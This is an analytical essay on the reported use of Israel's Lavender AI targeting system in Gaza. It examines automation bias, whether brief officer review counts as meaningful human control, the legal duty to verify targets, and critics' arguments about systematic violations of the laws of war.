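Users' knowledge and confidence affect how much they rely on a system. The brief's example is a Tesla driver who was watching a film when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel, and the collision killed him. B.'s confidence in Lavender would fall into this category.

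Poor design can mislead even highly trained users. Earlier research cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found that people are more likely to rely too much on a system when it recommends a specific action, and when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. Lavender's score from 1 to 100 could have helped officers pick out doubtful names, if they saw it and understood what it meant.

To illustrate the organisation's role, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two American air-defence systems with very similar automatic functions. The US Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot missiles, and critics said its training relied on rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, which killed three people. In some of these, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a soldier confirmed the attack on a misidentified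 target.

The US Navy taught crews of its AEGIS system to rely more on their own judgement, which carried a different risk. In 1988, under extreme stress, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that AEGIS had correctly identified as civilian, killing nearly 300 people.

The Patriot soldiers had the power to refuse, but they had learned from their guidance and training to react quickly and trust the system. Something similar may have happened with Lavender. The army had already approved its use, and after weeks of approving dozens of names a day, officers may have stopped seeing any point in checking. The CSET brief would class this as automation bias with an organisational cause, while Jovchevski and colleagues would call at least some of it wrongful use. The practical question is whether officers would have checked more if the army had asked them to.

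### Why the cause matters

If the officers showed automation bias, training and better software could help. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest adding friction to decision-support systems, with tools that make users reflect on a recommendation or give them reasons to doubt it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users and more consistent design.

These measures would achieve little if the army had told officers to accept the list. An officer could click through a prompt in a few seconds and approve the name anyway. Commanders would have to change the instruction, require officers to open the evidence and give them time to read it. At ten minutes per name, ten officers would have needed about 77 eight-hour days to review the whole list at its peak, so commanders would have had to assign more reviewers or attack far fewer people.

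The military's internal records could help show which explanation is right, or how far each applies.

| Record | Evidence of automation bias | Evidence of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Written orders | Officers had to open the intelligence but skipped it | Officers could approve names without opening it |
| Rejection rates | They fell gradually, or differed widely between officers under the same rules | They fell across many units soon after the army approved the lists |
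| Review times | Checks stayed short even on quiet days | Checks became longer when commanders demanded fewer targets |
| Logs of opened files | Officers had access and time but rarely looked | Officers had no access, or stopped looking after the approval |

None of these records would be enough alone. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected roughly one in ten. A much lower rejection rate would show that they missed most of the mistakes, but not why. The most useful comparison would be between the same officers' decisions before and after the approval. Even if investigators found no written order, commanders could have set the policy orally, since Abraham's sources described superiors shouting for more targets.

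## Whether brief review counts as meaningful human control

Governments and scholars have never agreed on a definition of meaningful human control, and no treaty sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement. For Lavender, this means that the officer reviewing a name must understand the system, have access to the evidence, have time to weigh it and be able to refuse approval. Someone must also be responsible for the result.

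### Applying the conditions to the reported review

An officer needs to know how often Lavender is wrong, and about whom, but he doesn't need to know how it works internally, just as a doctor can use a blood test without knowing its chemistry. Abraham's sources knew the 10 per cent figure and could describe typical mistakes, so they knew some of this. But the figure came from a single sample, and B. said the threshold kept changing. The sources did not say whether anyone told reviewers when it changed, or whether reviewers saw each man's score.

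The reported review looks weakest on access to evidence. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence, and they needed very little of it to check a target's sex. They must have had some access, since B. said that hearing a voice was enough for that check. It is unknown whether they could also have opened a man's call records, or how long that would have taken.

The time an officer needs to review a target depends on what others have already done. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a senior commander if analysts have spent months on his file, but it is not enough to work out whether a stranger belongs to an armed group. For junior militants, the sources described no earlier work except Lavender's.

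B. could apparently reject a name when he heard a woman's voice. None of the officers Abraham quotes describes rejecting a man because the evidence was weak, or says how a superior would have responded. They said the army in effect asked them to treat the AI's output as an order, which suggests that refusing would have been difficult.

Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) reports that Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned of gaps in responsibility when officers rely on automated systems. The law may leave less of a gap than they feared, since Andersin (2025), in *The use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the law of targeting*, holds that commanders remain responsible for judging proportionality whatever the AI recommends. In practice, accountability also depends on someone finding out when an officer approved the wrong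 man. Abraham's sources said the army had dropped its usual checks after strikes on junior militants to save time, whereas the military lists such a check as the last of its seven stages.

If the sources are right, reviewers of targets marked as junior militants had too little evidence and time, and probably too little power to refuse, for their review to count as meaningful human control. That conclusion would change if the separate verifying officer described in the military's rules made the checks that B. did not, because several people can share control of a decision.

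### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict has a more precise standard. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Israel has not joined the treaty, but the Red Cross lists the same duty in its study of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

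A later treaty on mines and booby traps, which Human Rights Watch cites, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Under that definition, whether a 20-second check breaches the duty depends on whether the officer or his commanders could practicably have done more.

One officer Abraham cites argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth the manpower. That implies the army could have checked each man more carefully if it had attacked fewer of them. A defender of the policy could reply that military considerations are part of the definition, and that in October 2023 Israel was under rocket fire and short of analysts. Human Rights Watch, however, argues that an army that chooses a fast, AI-enabled method of attack can't then use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

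This is persuasive for a strike on a man asleep at home, whom the army could usually have watched for another day. It is less persuasive if waiting would have allowed him to take part in an attack. It is also an interpretation rather than settled law, since Human Rights Watch supports it with a law journal article and cites no court ruling.

*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, examines the legal problems of these systems across the stages of planning an attack. Dorsey and Bo had already discussed the harm to civilians from speed in targeting in a post for Opinio Juris, published on 4 April 2024, the day after Abraham's report. In *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey concentrates on proportionality and argues that relying too much on computer models can displace the contextual judgement the law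 requires and may make civilian harm seem normal.

Legal scholars have also asked where in the process the duty to verify applies. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In Lavender's case, this means deciding which members of Hamas an army may lawfully attack, establishing that a particular man is one of them, and then confirming that he is the person at this address or using this phone. Checking that he is male contributes almost nothing to any of these steps. An officer could check the address carefully and still kill a civil servant if his superiors had got the first step wrong.

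Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 civil society groups, points out in its comment on Lavender that the law also requires an army to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But the law sets no percentage for how much doubt is too much. A list that is 90 per cent accurate leaves some doubt about every man on it, and an officer can reduce that doubt only by looking at evidence about the man himself.

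None of this makes decision-support systems unlawful as such. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) summarizes proponents' argument that faster analysis and better pattern recognition could reduce human error and limit civilian harm. Andersin accepts that these systems can support military decisions but sees serious risks when armies use them at great speed and scale. She argues that to comply with the law, armies would have to slow their decisions down, review targets thoroughly, train commanders to understand the technology and use representative training data. By that standard, Lavender could have been lawful if analysts used it as an aid, as the military says, but unlawful if they used it as Abraham's sources describe.

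Woodcock, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, warns that the standard may shift. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), she notes that terms such as "feasible precautions" are vague and get their meaning from how people interpret them. If many armies treat a quick approval as reasonable, their lawyers may come to see it as all that is feasible.

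### Why Rehak and Woodcock call the violations systematic

In June 2026 Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, published the paper *Automating civilian harm*. They argue that Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law, and explained their reasoning in an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026).

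Rehak says Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, a method for cases in which developers have some confirmed examples of what they are looking for but no confirmed examples of anything else. The known militants were the confirmed examples, and the developers had not established the status of anyone else in Gaza.

Each person's score therefore measures how closely they resemble those militants. Once someone sets a threshold, Woodcock says, everyone above it "becomes a target for military strikes". The law allows an army to attack fighters, and to attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Resembling a militant does not put a person in either category, since a fighter's brother may have the same contacts and habits.

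The rest of the argument concerns what happens to the people above the threshold, given that attacks were timed for when a man was at home and the numbers of civilian deaths were preset. According to *Zwanzig Sekunden pro Ziel* (2026), a German blog post about the interview, Woodcock concludes that the system breached distinction, precautions and proportionality by design rather than through isolated mistakes.

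Rehak argued similarly in a May 2026 talk, summarised in Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz's *Bericht* (2026). He considers the configuration itself a mass violation, including the ability to lower the threshold on days when the system found too few enemies. He also argues that misclassification is inherent in such systems, so the military can't dismiss it as unfortunate exceptions.

The argument is strongest on the fixed numbers of civilian deaths allowed. A commander has to judge proportionality for each attack, and setting a number in advance for a whole class of men doesn't meet that requirement unless commanders treated it only as an upper limit and still weighed each strike, as the military says its rules require.

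Rehak and Woodcock's argument that the targeting violated the principle of distinction depends on the human review having been nominal. If officers examined the evidence on each man, a score above the threshold only led them to open his file and didn't by itself make him a target. Their paper therefore can't independently confirm Abraham's account, because its legal conclusion relies on reporting like his. A known error rate wouldn't be enough to establish a violation, since human analysts also make mistakes and the law tolerates an honest mistake after feasible checks. The violation would lie in accepting the errors without making those checks.

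Rehak goes much further in *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (2026), the summary of another talk, and calls civilian harm the actual goal of such systems. The officers' testimony doesn't establish this. The officers described commanders who knowingly accepted civilian deaths in order to kill militants, which may also be unlawful but is a different accusation.

### Whether a longer review would help

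Andersin's remedies would fix the review of individual targets. The army could probably have given officers more time for each one. According to the netzpolitik.org interview, the output was around 1,000 potential targets a day. At ten minutes each, 21 officers could review that many in an eight-hour shift. If the intelligence was available to them, they could have caught some of the mistakes that B. described, such as when a militant had given his phone to his son.

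Other critics think the threshold, the training data and the number of targets largely settle the outcome before an officer sees a name. In an invented example, a system set at a high threshold marks 20,000 men, 10 per cent of them by mistake. Commanders then lower the threshold and add 10,000 names, half of them mistakes.

| | Names | Wrong names before review | Wrong names left if review catches half | Wrong names left if review catches 80 per cent |
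|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Lower threshold | 30,000 | 7,000 | 3,500 | 1,400 |

With the lower threshold, a review that catches half the mistakes leaves more wrong names than the higher threshold would without review. A much better review would leave fewer. So the critics are right that the threshold can matter more than the review, but a longer review would make a substantial difference unless officers remained bad at finding mistakes.

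Even with more time and information, reviewers might still miss some kinds of mistake. An officer with an hour and a complete file could discover that Lavender had confused two men with the same name, but he could not correct a definition of "militant" that was too broad. If his orders counted an employee of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as a militant, a careful officer would confirm that the man worked there and approve him as a target.

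Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies human agency in military AI, treats agency as distributed between people and machines, which makes final approval only one place to look for control. Human Rights Watch cites her work on algorithmic bias to support its warning that an operator may be unable to see that a system's inferences are unreliable. Noah Sylvia of RUSI suggests that human involvement arguably matters most in choosing the threshold.

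Ben Daniel makes the broadest version of this argument. In his view, when officers spend only seconds approving each of thousands of targets, their signatures show very little about who is being killed or on what scale. He recounts a report in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that about two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the military's chief of staff, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

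Ben Daniel says AI helped to close this gap. The figures only partly support his claim. The first 1,500 targets amount to about 750 a day, while 15,000 over 35 days is about 430 a day, so the pace fell. AI may have allowed the army to keep bombing after it had used up the targets it had prepared before the war. But the total also includes buildings and other sites, and it doesn't show how many targets came from Lavender.

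His legal point doesn't depend on these numbers. The laws of war apply to each attack separately, so every strike could pass review while the total number of deaths became enormous. This would be true even if every officer spent an hour on every name and made no mistakes. He is criticizing the law's limits more than the review, and no standard for individual reviewers could fix those limits.

### Control through the chain of command

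The Israeli military replies that people control the process at every stage of approval. In a statement to The Washington Post, quoted by Slashdot, it said that its tools had, if anything, "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has also played down the technology, likening Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet.

Lavender's threshold supports part of this reply. People set it, and a commander who raises or lowers it has more influence over who dies than any officer reviewing names. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* also argues that Israel makes every decision to strike with near-comprehensive knowledge of the location and the expected casualties. That would give Israel a great deal of control over civilian harm, but knowing who is in a house doesn't establish that one of them is a militant.

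Meaningful human control requires commanders to know what they are approving. A former senior military official told The Washington Post that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI, according to NZ Herald. This made the findings difficult to evaluate. A commander who believes that an analyst has investigated a man has no particular reason to send the file back. If reports on Lavender's targets had the same omission, the later approvals were a weaker check than the number of stages suggests.

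Controlling a policy also differs from controlling an attack. A commander who sets a threshold decides roughly how many mistakes to accept, but not whether a particular man is one of them. An interviewee in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* described setting the parameters by which an algorithm can allow civilian deaths as "the ultimate abdication of responsibility". Rehak drew nearly the opposite conclusion in his May talk, saying that debates about whether machines or people decide distract from the responsibility of political leaders, military commanders and the companies involved.

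Rehak and the military therefore agree that people were in charge. If they are right, the chain-of-command argument is a reply to the claim that a machine took over. But it is a poor defence against the charge of unlawful killing, because commanders remain responsible for the threshold, the permitted civilian deaths and the instructions on how to review a name.

### From autonomous weapons to decision-support systems

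For more than a decade, campaigners used the idea of meaningful human control mainly to argue against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots acknowledges that Lavender processes data and that a person separately decides whether to strike, but still regards the system as an example of the loss of meaningful human control.

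A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered this case, and an army could comply with such a ban by adding an officer who approves everything. Campaigners who want to close that loophole have to say what the officer must be able to do, which again raises the questions of evidence, time and the power to refuse.

This shift began before Abraham's report. The Red Cross and the Geneva Academy had published an expert report on AI in military decision-making a month earlier, in March 2024. Abraham's report added testimony from people who had done the work. Other conflicts have since kept attention on the subject. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) opens with the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed at least 157 people.

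UN experts responded to Abraham's report within weeks. On 15 April 2024, a group of them issued a statement, cited in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), deploring the use of "purported AI" in the destruction of homes in Gaza. Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told +972 Magazine that overreliance on such systems gave the devastation a veneer of rationality. These experts work independently, so neither comment was a UN finding.

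Human Rights Watch has made the most direct use of the testimony in policy. In a briefing for informal UN talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, it cited Lavender as its example of officers relying on a system's output. It called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to limit the speed and scale of such systems to what users can mentally handle, and ensure that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice.

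B. described only his own habit of spending about 20 seconds on each target, but some retellings have changed his testimony. Human Rights Watch writes that "intelligence officers" reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each nomination. *Zwanzig Sekunden pro Ziel* gives 20 seconds as the maximum time a person had, and the summary of Rehak's talk says that often only about 20 seconds were available. If B. could have taken longer, lack of time was not what made his review inadequate, and giving reviewers more time would not be enough to fix the problem.
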